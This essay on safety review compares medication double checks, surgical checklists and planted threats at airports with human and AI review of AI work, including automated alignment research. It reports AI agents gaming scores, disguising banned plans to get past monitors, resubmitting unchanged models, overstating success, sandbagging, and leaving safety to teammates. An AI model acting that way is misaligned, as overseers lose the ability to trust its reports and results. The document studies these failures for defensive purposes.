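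But frequent releases make it less disruptive to hold one back. A late shuttle delayed the flights behind it, while an AI company that misses one release date may have another a month later. The company can also restrict or withdraw a released model that runs on its own computers, which NASA could not do with a shuttle after launch. A safety authority at an AI company might therefore find it easier to order a short delay than its counterpart at NASA would.

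Internal reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI already criticise the case for a release. An authority like the one the Board proposed would also control the testing standards, decide which faults count as anomalies and have sole power to waive a required test. It would need a budget that the managers responsible for the release could not cut, and enough engineers to rerun important tests itself. Its staff would still work for the company, and many might own shares in it, so they would be less independent of it than the Aerospace Corporation is of the companies whose rockets it checks.

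## Second checkers in hospitals and planted threats at airports

Even an independent safety authority needs people to carry out its checks. An obvious way to strengthen a check is to have a second person repeat it, as hospitals have done with medicines for decades. At airports, X-ray machines add false guns and bombs to the images of passengers' bags, which keeps screeners alert and records how many of these they miss. A second checker usually adds less than people expect, because the two checks are rarely independent. The evidence for planted threats is more encouraging, though it comes mostly from laboratories. Planted errors also let a team estimate how many real errors its reviewers have missed.

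### What a second check ought to add

Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in a batch of work. If an equally good colleague checks the same batch independently, she should catch 70% of the errors he missed, leaving 9% of the total. Together they catch 91%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses these figures to explain why safety-critical industries assign two people to one task. If each reviewer catches a share p of the errors:

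share caught by two reviewers = 1 − (1 − p)²

The formula holds only if the colleague works as hard as she would alone, his answer does not influence hers, and the errors he missed are no harder for her to find than the rest. But some errors are harder to find than others, so two conscientious people tend to miss the same ones.

### Double checks of medication

In an independent double check, a second nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose and inspects the syringe without hearing her colleague's answer. In a primed check, the colleague first tells her something, such as the drug's name or the dose he calculated. She then tends to look for confirmation, much as a reviewer does after seeing an AI assistant's grade.

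*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study that Westbrook's team published in 2021. Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and told nurses not to share details with each other. The nurses did 36 of these checks (1%) independently. Another 3,296 were primed, meaning that one nurse shared details with the other, and nurses skipped or did not finish the remaining 231.

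Double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, and the others had 71. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, so most of these errors may not have been dangerous. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the data were consistent with double-checking lowering the odds of an error by about a third, raising them by about a fifth, or anything in between. Primed checks therefore had no clear benefit. The study could not test independent checks because nurses almost never did them.

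Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and the difference remained after adjustment. A second look may help more when a nurse asks for it because she is unsure. But nurses chose to double-check more often when they were not multitasking, and the adjustment may not have fully removed the effect of that.

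*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip these checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. It also notes that a completed record does not show that anyone checked independently. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found a similar gap in the research, with few of its 13 studies separating independent checks from primed ones. The studies were also of very uneven quality.

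Westbrook's team has since tested independent checks directly in a randomised trial published in March 2026. In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs to prepare simulated doses with planted errors. The last column of the table applies the formula to the rates for nurses working alone.

| Nurses | Errors caught alone | Errors caught with an independent double check | Predicted for two fully independent checks |
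|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |

Overall, the second check produced about half the predicted gain. Experienced nurses got nearly all of the predicted gain, while newer nurses got none. The newer nurses caught more errors alone than as the first of two checkers, perhaps because they expected their colleague to catch what they missed. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task because others share it.

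Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She estimates that second checks take about 300 nursing hours a day at one children's hospital. She also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory checks for high-risk drugs and saw no rise in errors or deaths among 4,417 patients over 40 months. If most of that unit's checks were primed, as most were in Sydney, it would have lost little by dropping them.

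Her case is strong against primed checks but weaker against independent ones, which caught more errors overall in her own trial. She objects that independent checks are impractical, because nurses said they could not do them on a busy ward, and in the trial the checks added about five minutes to each set of medicines. A safety team can make its checks independent more easily, because its software can hide both the first reviewer's grade and the AI assistant's.

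### Partners who check less

Adding a second person to watch an automated system can also fail to reduce errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared 48 pairs with 48 students working alone in a flight simulation and found no benefit from a second crew member. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the gauges, although the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals. The study did not record how often each person looked at the gauges, so the co-pilots may have been too busy to help, or each partner may have relied on the other.

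*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured checking directly. Thirty-six people spent about 48 minutes running a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to compare an automated system's diagnoses with the raw readings. Half of them believed that a partner at the next desk was doing the same comparisons and that only the team's result would count.

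People working alone fully checked about 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those who thought they had a partner checked about 85. Two partners together covered 125, not significantly more than one person working alone. If each partner had checked as often as the people working alone, and independently of the other, the two would have covered about 137.

The automated system never failed in that experiment, but it did in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. Other participants with partners, who expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards, monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals. A team that adds a second reviewer therefore has good reason to record each reviewer's findings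 separately.

Cymek's 2024 experiments show that a second checker can help when nothing else competes for the checker's attention. Participants searched blurred images resembling mammograms for a hidden letter E. Those working alone found about 40% of the targets. Pairs found 71% when neither partner could see the other's marks, slightly more than the 64% that the formula predicts. The pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over 320 images compared with 1.6 for those working alone.

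In another of these experiments, the second inspectors saw accurate marks that they believed their partner had made. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. This was not significantly less time than people working alone spent, and pairs still found far more than individuals after the partner's marks stopped appearing. But in an earlier experiment, where participants had two other tasks to do at the same time, second checkers who saw a reliable partner's results cut their effort substantially. A reviewer in the week before a release and a senior engineer signing off changes that a colleague has already approved are probably closer to that situation.

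The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students inspect pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and the others worked after a robot had supposedly marked the defects it found. The robot missed five defects near the end. Students who worked after it found an average of 3.3 of the five, while those working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered almost all of each board, took their time and said they had tried hard. The students who worked with the robot were probably paying less attention, which the search records did not capture.

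### AI agents that leave safety to each other

A safety team short of people might ask several AI agents to check each other instead. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that such agents can also leave a shared problem for someone else. They had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. It could not do both, so the agents had to trade one off against the other.

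A single agent usually favoured safety more than a team did. With Claude Mythos Preview, programs built by a manager agent and eight coder agents caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs built by one agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less with two less capable models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A good result on one task therefore does not reliably predict how the same model will behave in a team on another.

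The researchers had another Claude model read the records to find out what went wrong in the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients and to fix it once they knew. These three behaviours statistically accounted for about 84% of the gap, but much less on the news task. The cause probably differs from social loafing in people, because developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent told to write one module may treat a fault in the whole system as outside its job.

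Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Making one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file, worked better. Across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team, though the effect was uneven. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, and it raised the share by about 32 points on average.

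Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks that forced a choice between safety and business goals, so the gains may not be the same size in reviews of evaluation code. Still, a team should not treat approval by eight agents as eight independent checks. NASA's readiness reviews had a similar weakness before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, because nobody was accountable even though everyone signed.

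### Surgical checklists

A checklist can prevent this kind of gap by assigning each check to a particular moment. Operating teams using the World Health Organization's surgical checklist stop before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. At each stop, they confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity and the number of sponges used. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

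Ontario later required its hospitals to use a surgical checklist. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 of those hospitals before and after they adopted one. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but these differences could easily be due to chance. If the checklist had nearly halved deaths, as in the earlier study, the death rate would have dropped to about 0.4%, and a study of that size would almost certainly have detected the change.

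One explanation is that Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without stopping to check. The hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but the Sydney nurses also double-checked nearly every dose and did so properly only 1% of the time. The hospitals in the 2009 study introduced the checklist with more training and local support. Ontario's patients also had fewer complications to begin with, which left less room for improvement. The 2009 study had no comparison hospitals, so some of its gains may have come from other changes, or from staff taking more care because researchers were watching.

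These explanations are compatible, and the two studies cannot show how much each contributed. Checklist wording can matter too. In one hospital simulation, an explicit instruction to check the patient's identity raised detection of identity errors by 65 percentage points, while general reminders helped less. For a safety team, "run the grader on a long solution known to be correct" is therefore probably a better checklist item than "check the grader".

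### Why people miss rare targets

Even a careful person working alone misses a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and later experiments found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Unlike complacency about automation, it occurs even when the searcher has no machine to rely on and no other task to distract them.

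*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the likely causes of the effect. People who seldom find a target may stop searching sooner, want stronger evidence before they call something a target, or no longer pay attention to the features that targets have.

Researchers have tried making people wait before answering, showing them the image in two halves and using eye-tracking to point out areas they had not looked at, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones. Filming people during the search improved their detection in general but did not remove this difference. Evidence on using two searchers is mixed.

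Wolfe's group had more success when they inserted a short run of images in which targets were common and told people after each one whether they had been right. Becker and colleagues repeated this with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among similar shapes. One in ten of the 250 ordinary screens contained a T. When the researchers added 50 screens with feedback, students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens without raising more false alarms. Scattering the extra screens through the session worked about as well as grouping them.

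Further experiments showed that the benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both T and O, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Eye-tracking showed that they looked more readily at items resembling the letter they had often seen planted, but did not inspect more items on each screen. Feedback seemed to matter less than the impression that targets were common.

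### False threats in real bags

Airports apply the same idea through threat image projection. An X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately identifies it as projected. The system also records the share of projected threats she finds. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many European airports, a screener who falls below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

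Screeners at the airport they studied found 88% of the projected threats, and earlier studies elsewhere reported about 80% to 90%. These figures do not show what share of real threats screeners find. Nobody knows how many real weapons pass unnoticed, so it is very hard to prove that projection helps screeners catch more of them. The best evidence that projection should help comes from laboratory experiments like those by Becker and colleagues.

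The score also depends on how realistic the false threats look. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation. For example, a gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The screeners found such problems in 65% of the images that projected a threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those that used a bag.

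Screeners considered about two thirds of the images realistic. If a screener found all of the unrealistic images and 88% overall, she would have found only about 82% of the realistic ones. She might also learn to look for odd edges and angles instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, because screeners considered most of the images realistic.

### Forty planted errors in an AI assistant's work

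A safety team could do something similar with its AI assistant's output. Suppose the assistant has summarised 1,000 transcripts. Before the review, a colleague plants an error in each of 40 summaries and keeps a list. The reviewers know that there are planted errors, but not how many or where. Afterwards, the colleague uses the list to restore the original summaries, so that no planted errors end up in the system card.

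The reviewers find 28 of the 40 planted errors, which is 70%. With only 40 errors, that figure is imprecise, and the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 82%. They also find 14 errors that nobody planted. If they caught 70% of the genuine errors too, the summaries originally contained about 20:

genuine errors in total ≈ 14 ÷ 0.70 = 20

About six genuine errors therefore remain. At a detection rate of 82%, the estimate would be about three, and at 55% it would be about 12. The uncertainty is somewhat wider than that range, because luck also affects how many genuine errors the reviewers find. Even at a detection rate of exactly 70%, they could easily find anywhere from 10 to 18 of 20 errors.

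The method gives a team a reason to act that an ordinary review does not. After correcting 14 errors, most teams would probably feel that the review had gone well. An estimate that six more remain, and perhaps 12, might persuade them to reread the most important transcripts.

Planted errors can also reveal checks that people have skipped. If the errors are spread over all 1,000 summaries and the reviewers have time to read only half, they will find at most about half of the errors, however attentive they are.

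### When planted errors are too easy

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as genuine ones. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors but only 35% of the genuine ones, the 14 genuine errors they found came from about 40, and 26 remain instead of six. Nobody could detect this from the planted errors alone, because reviewers would catch 70% of them in either case.

Some simple errors are harder to notice than others. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, 63% of participants noticed an expired drug but only 55% noticed a documented allergy. Nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates, while doctors were better at spotting allergies. A team that planted only the errors its own reviewers were good at finding would overestimate how well they catch errors in general.

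AI mistakes may be especially hard to imitate. A person planting an error will probably change a number or reverse a conclusion, which then conflicts with the surrounding text. When a language model misreads a transcript, it may write a fluent summary in which every sentence supports the same wrong reading. It may also leave out the one passage that mattered, and a reviewer who reads only the summary would see no sign of the omission. Errors invented by a model may look more natural, but the model may not be able to produce on request the kinds of mistakes it makes in real use.

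The best source of planted errors is probably the assistant's own past mistakes, especially those that reviewers missed and somebody found later. The team can put these into new work with the details changed. They are still a biased sample, because they exclude mistakes that nobody has found. The experiments by Becker and colleagues also suggest that variety matters, since reviewers who keep finding altered numbers may get better only at finding altered numbers.

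A team can estimate how many errors remain without planting any by comparing the lists of two independent reviewers. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists, then the second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12. Her detection rate is therefore about 50%, so her 10 errors are about half of a total of 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. If both reviewers find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap more and the estimate of what remains is too low. The method also fails if the reviewers talk to each other first.

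Combining the two safeguards would be better than using either alone. Planted errors let a team score each reviewer separately, and in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, expecting individual feedback stopped partners from checking less. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on a safety team. A team that tried it would have to use the scores carefully, because reviewers who fear punishment for a low score have a reason to ask which errors are planted.

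### Two hundred clean checks

Suppose reviewers check 200 of an assistant's summaries, chosen at random, and all of them are correct. The assistant could still make errors on others. If its error rate is p, the chance that 200 random summaries contain no errors is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. So the team can say, with the usual 95% confidence, only that the error rate is no higher than about 1.5%.

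Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n checks without an error, the highest plausible error rate is about 3 ÷ n. For 200 checks, that is 1.5%, so if the assistant wrote 2,000 summaries, as many as 30 could be wrong. The team would need about 3,000 error-free checks to lower that limit to 0.1%, but it has only 2,000 summaries.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the summaries they check. If they catch only 70% of planted errors, their 200 checks are equivalent to about 140 perfect ones, and the limit rises to about 2.1%, or 43 of the 2,000 summaries. A sample of this size can't rule out a single hidden episode of deception. A team that cares about even one would do better to have people read the transcripts most likely to contain one in full, as with risky code changes.

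## AI agents doing alignment research: what the human checks caught

AI agents can now run an alignment experiment from the first idea to the written result, so people have to judge a whole piece of research instead of a summary or a code change. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies of these automated alignment researchers (AARs). In both, the agents outscored human researchers, and some cheated. The checks caught several cheats, but the agents worked on problems with a clear numerical score, which much of safety research lacks.

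### From 0.23 to 0.97

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, concerns the problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisor. To imitate it, the researchers had a weak model teach a stronger one by showing it what the weak model thought were good answers. Some of those answers were wrong, so the strong model had to become better than its teacher. The study scored each teaching method by the performance gap recovered:

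performance gap recovered = (strong model's result after weak teaching − weak model's result) ÷ (strong model's best possible result − weak model's result)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model gets 65% after learning from the weak model, it has recovered 0.25 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days, sharing their findings on a forum and sending each idea to a server for scoring. They scored 0.97 after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents worked about seven times as many hours, but cost far less per hour than people.

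The agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the gap on the chat tasks they used to develop it, but a team that stopped testing there would have over-trusted it. The method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics but only 0.47 on code, and the agents' second-best method made the results on code worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that it tried only one idea there, with a simple scoring method, but it also thinks that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

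Some agents also gamed the score. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a coding task, an agent was supposed to have the model predict whether code was correct, but it realised it could run the code against tests and read off the result. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

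The mathematics trick would have passed many ordinary checks because the score was accurate, and the strong model did give more correct answers. The entry was worthless because it had removed the weak teacher that the experiment was about, and only someone who looked at the method could have known that.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) applied the approach to ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, run it for about 30 minutes, see the score and try again.

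Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed on three to five benchmarks. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score 0%, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The best methods scored between 26% for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

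For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the human result.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see how their ideas performed and revise them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both raised the score and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities, but first attempts often fail like this.

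Picking the highest of so many scores also overstates how well that method works. Suppose 150 methods all truly close 50% of the distance, and random error typically shifts each measurement by four points. The highest score would probably be about 60%, even though that method is no better than the rest.

### What each safeguard was for

The August study had several safeguards to keep the agents or a lucky score from misleading the researchers. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, reasons, data and settings. The system froze the text and published it unchanged alongside the result. This guards against explaining a result to suit oneself after seeing it, as Columbia's engineers did when they found reasons to discount Crater's alarming prediction. The papers also gave people something to read, since nobody could rerun all 1,601 methods.

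For each fault, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents. This held-out test guards against assuming that a rising score means progress. The operating system blocked the agents from reading the test data, so the researchers did not have to rely on telling them not to look. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out test.

A held-out test stops being independent once somebody uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues used theirs to pick a method for further testing, so they needed another test that they hadn't used in the selection. They chose Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model scores the responses. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every fault and length of conversation.

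In an early trial from the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But in this trial the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so a good Petri score was no longer independent evidence that the model had improved.

A separate evaluator did all the scoring. It loaded the trained model the agent submitted, ran the tests and returned only total scores. The researchers therefore never had to rely on an agent's account of its own success, which is tempting to accept when it is well written and time is short. Anthropic lacked this separation when its staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the tests used to evaluate that same model.

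Two AI monitors checked the code before training. One looked for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data. The other compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the paper misdescribed it or left out an important detail. This guards against reviewers reading a fluent description and skipping the code. The evaluator would score only the exact version that had been approved, so an agent could not change the code after the check. Anthropic's lawyers had no such rule for a citation they had already found, and Claude got its title wrong when formatting it.

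These safeguards still left gaps. The monitor that looked for shortcuts ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so it may have shared their blind spots. People inspected each benchmark before accepting it, but they read only about 25 examples and 25 model responses. Even if all 25 examples were free of faults, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the fault rate.

The check on general abilities was also weaker than a "pass" suggests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a method could lower a score by up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. On a test of following instructions, the reported methods scored below the untrained models for all ten faults, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop alone could be due to chance, but ten out of ten would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times if the results were independent. They were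 not fully independent, because some runs shared a model and all used the same questions, but the pattern still suggests a real decline that the ten separate checks missed.

### Thirty-nine cheats

After each run, an AI monitor searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each suspicious record in full. Chen and colleagues report 39 cases among the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%.

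In 26 of the cheating cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight they tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one cheat, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result.

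This is encouraging, but the 2.4% includes only cheating that a Claude model recognised. If that model caught 80% of the cheating, it missed about ten cases. Chen and colleagues could have estimated its detection rate by planting known cheats in the records. They also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder might tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

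*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert. Zhang's definition differs too much from Chen and colleagues' for a close comparison of their figures, but judging by either, a team running thousands of experiments should probably expect dozens of misleading ones.

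### When there is no score to trust

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The paper, published in May by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, focuses on hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and which people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding how much a set of honesty tests reveals about a model's behaviour after release.

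The August safeguards offer little protection there. Suppose an agent designs a test of honesty that a dishonest model can recognise and pass. Even if the frozen paper describes the test accurately, the code matches the paper and the evaluator calculates the score correctly, a held-out test built on the same idea would confirm the wrong conclusion. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work.

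Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to concentrate where reviewers are weakest, because developers train agents partly on human approval. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and reviewers would notice 80. Training then removes nine in ten of the noticeable errors and none of the others. The agent now makes 28 errors, of which reviewers would notice eight. Its work is much better, but the reviewers' detection rate has fallen from 80% to 29%. The same 20 errors still get through, and the reviewers now have more reason to trust the agent.

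Some mistakes may also be unlike any that a person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer could fix that in seconds, but might not think to look for it. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry, as engineers already do with AI-written code.

### Ten studies with one flaw

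Even if people check every study properly, they can make mistakes when they combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all support a model's safety but rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave. Counting them as ten independent pieces of evidence would make people far too confident that the model is safe.

As an invented example, suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding dangerous aims, and its agents run ten studies to check. Each study is certain to reassure the team if the model is safe, and has a 50% chance of exposing the model if it is dangerous. All ten are reassuring. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about one in 9,000.

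Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a flaw that would make their results reassuring whatever the model was like. For example, the model might be able to recognise the scenarios as tests. The chance that the model is dangerous is then about one in 90, which is 100 times higher. Ten more studies with the same possible flaw would barely change that figure, but one study that used a different method and did not share the flaw would halve it.

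A long list of studies that agree may be little better as evidence than a short one if the studies share assumptions. Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, although Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers share biases too. Some links between studies are easy to find, such as a shared technique, but others may stay hidden until the shared assumption fails.

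### Can reviewers treat it as ordinary science?

Science has always contained errors, and researchers usually correct them by testing each other's claims. In an April 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that much alignment research can work this way. Researchers can run an experiment, interpret it, predict the result of another and then run that one. He argues that people have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology, and that companies that want to automate other sciences will have strong reasons to improve methods for checking it.

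Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research (including threat models, overall strategies and safety cases), which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. But he thinks agents could first do a great deal of experimental work on how to evaluate research, and people could then use the results to check the conceptual work.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that combining varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk is partly a conceptual task. The ten studies mislead people at this step. The two sides differ more over experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even routine-looking work, such as automated testing for bad behaviour, involves judgements about which behaviours to look for and how to read a transcript. Carlsmith thinks scientists in other fields handle similar judgements reasonably well.

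His comparison is convincing for a single experiment that somebody has time to repeat, but less so for a release decision, because ordinary science may take years to correct an error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, adds that the most direct test of alignment can be too dangerous to run. A developer can test a trading program with pretend money and then with real money, but nobody can safely release a misaligned superintelligence to find out whether the research was right.

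A commenter on that note wrote that people also struggle to do alignment research without a measurable goal. This is a fair objection to any plan that treats human research as the safe alternative. Bowkis and colleagues do not deny it, but they expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. They support this mostly with argument, and they acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Human researchers given about 90 minutes and an AI-written audit report had difficulty finding deliberate faults in records of experiments.

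### Epoch AI's test of real work

Results from the research group Epoch AI suggest that agents are still weaker at research when they have no score to optimise. Epoch asked models to do tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

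*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of the six models in a follow-up test met the staff standard on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem if a team asks a model to review its own research.

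Epoch's staff could see that the work fell short. The tasks had no automatic score, but experts could judge the results by hand, so the tasks were not necessarily hard to supervise in Bowkis and colleagues' sense. This supports Carlsmith's view that people can evaluate a good deal of research without reducing it to one number. Judging the results took expert time, though, which a team would be short of before a release.

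### AI auditors and their false alarms

Teams already use AI to save some of that time. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. METR warned that it had delegated heavily to "often-unreliable AI agents" and might have missed their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing without questioning it.

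In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. When set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless transcripts, the strongest auditor caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Catching more of the bad behaviour meant accepting more false alarms.

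A 5% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose 20 of 2,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, and the auditor flags 16 of them along with 99 harmless ones. If a person needs 20 minutes per transcript, reviewing the 115 flagged ones takes about 38 hours, compared with 667 hours to read all 2,000. But only one flag in seven is genuine, and the auditor misses four cases. A reviewer who sees six false alarms for every real case may also start to clear flags too quickly.

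Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable where a team has to catch almost every case, but very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. With the rates in the example, the estimate is:

share of transcripts with sandbagging = (share flagged − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05)

The auditor flagged 5.75% of the transcripts. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, that gives the correct answer of 1%, or 20 transcripts. If the true false-alarm rate on this material were 4%, the same number of flags would imply about 2.3%, or 46 transcripts. When a behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate this much, and a new model may change that rate.

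Better auditors should reduce the problem. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable AI monitor was better at telling reward hacking from honest failure. An auditor's training also matters. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for finding concerning behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and added models with no concerning behaviour to find, which proved necessary to keep false alarms rare.

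### What a deadline would cut first

A team in a hurry would probably keep the checks that the software enforces. In the August study, an agent could not get a score until the monitors had approved its paper and code, and the system ran the evaluator automatically. Skipping these steps would have required changing the system and would have saved hardly any human time.

Work that comes after a good result is much easier to drop. In the April study, the agents had scored 0.97 before anyone tried the method on mathematics, code or Claude Sonnet 4. If a release had been two days away, a manager could reasonably have said that the experiment had succeeded and the remaining tests could wait. Those tests showed that the method was much less useful on code and had no clear benefit on Claude Sonnet 4, the production model.

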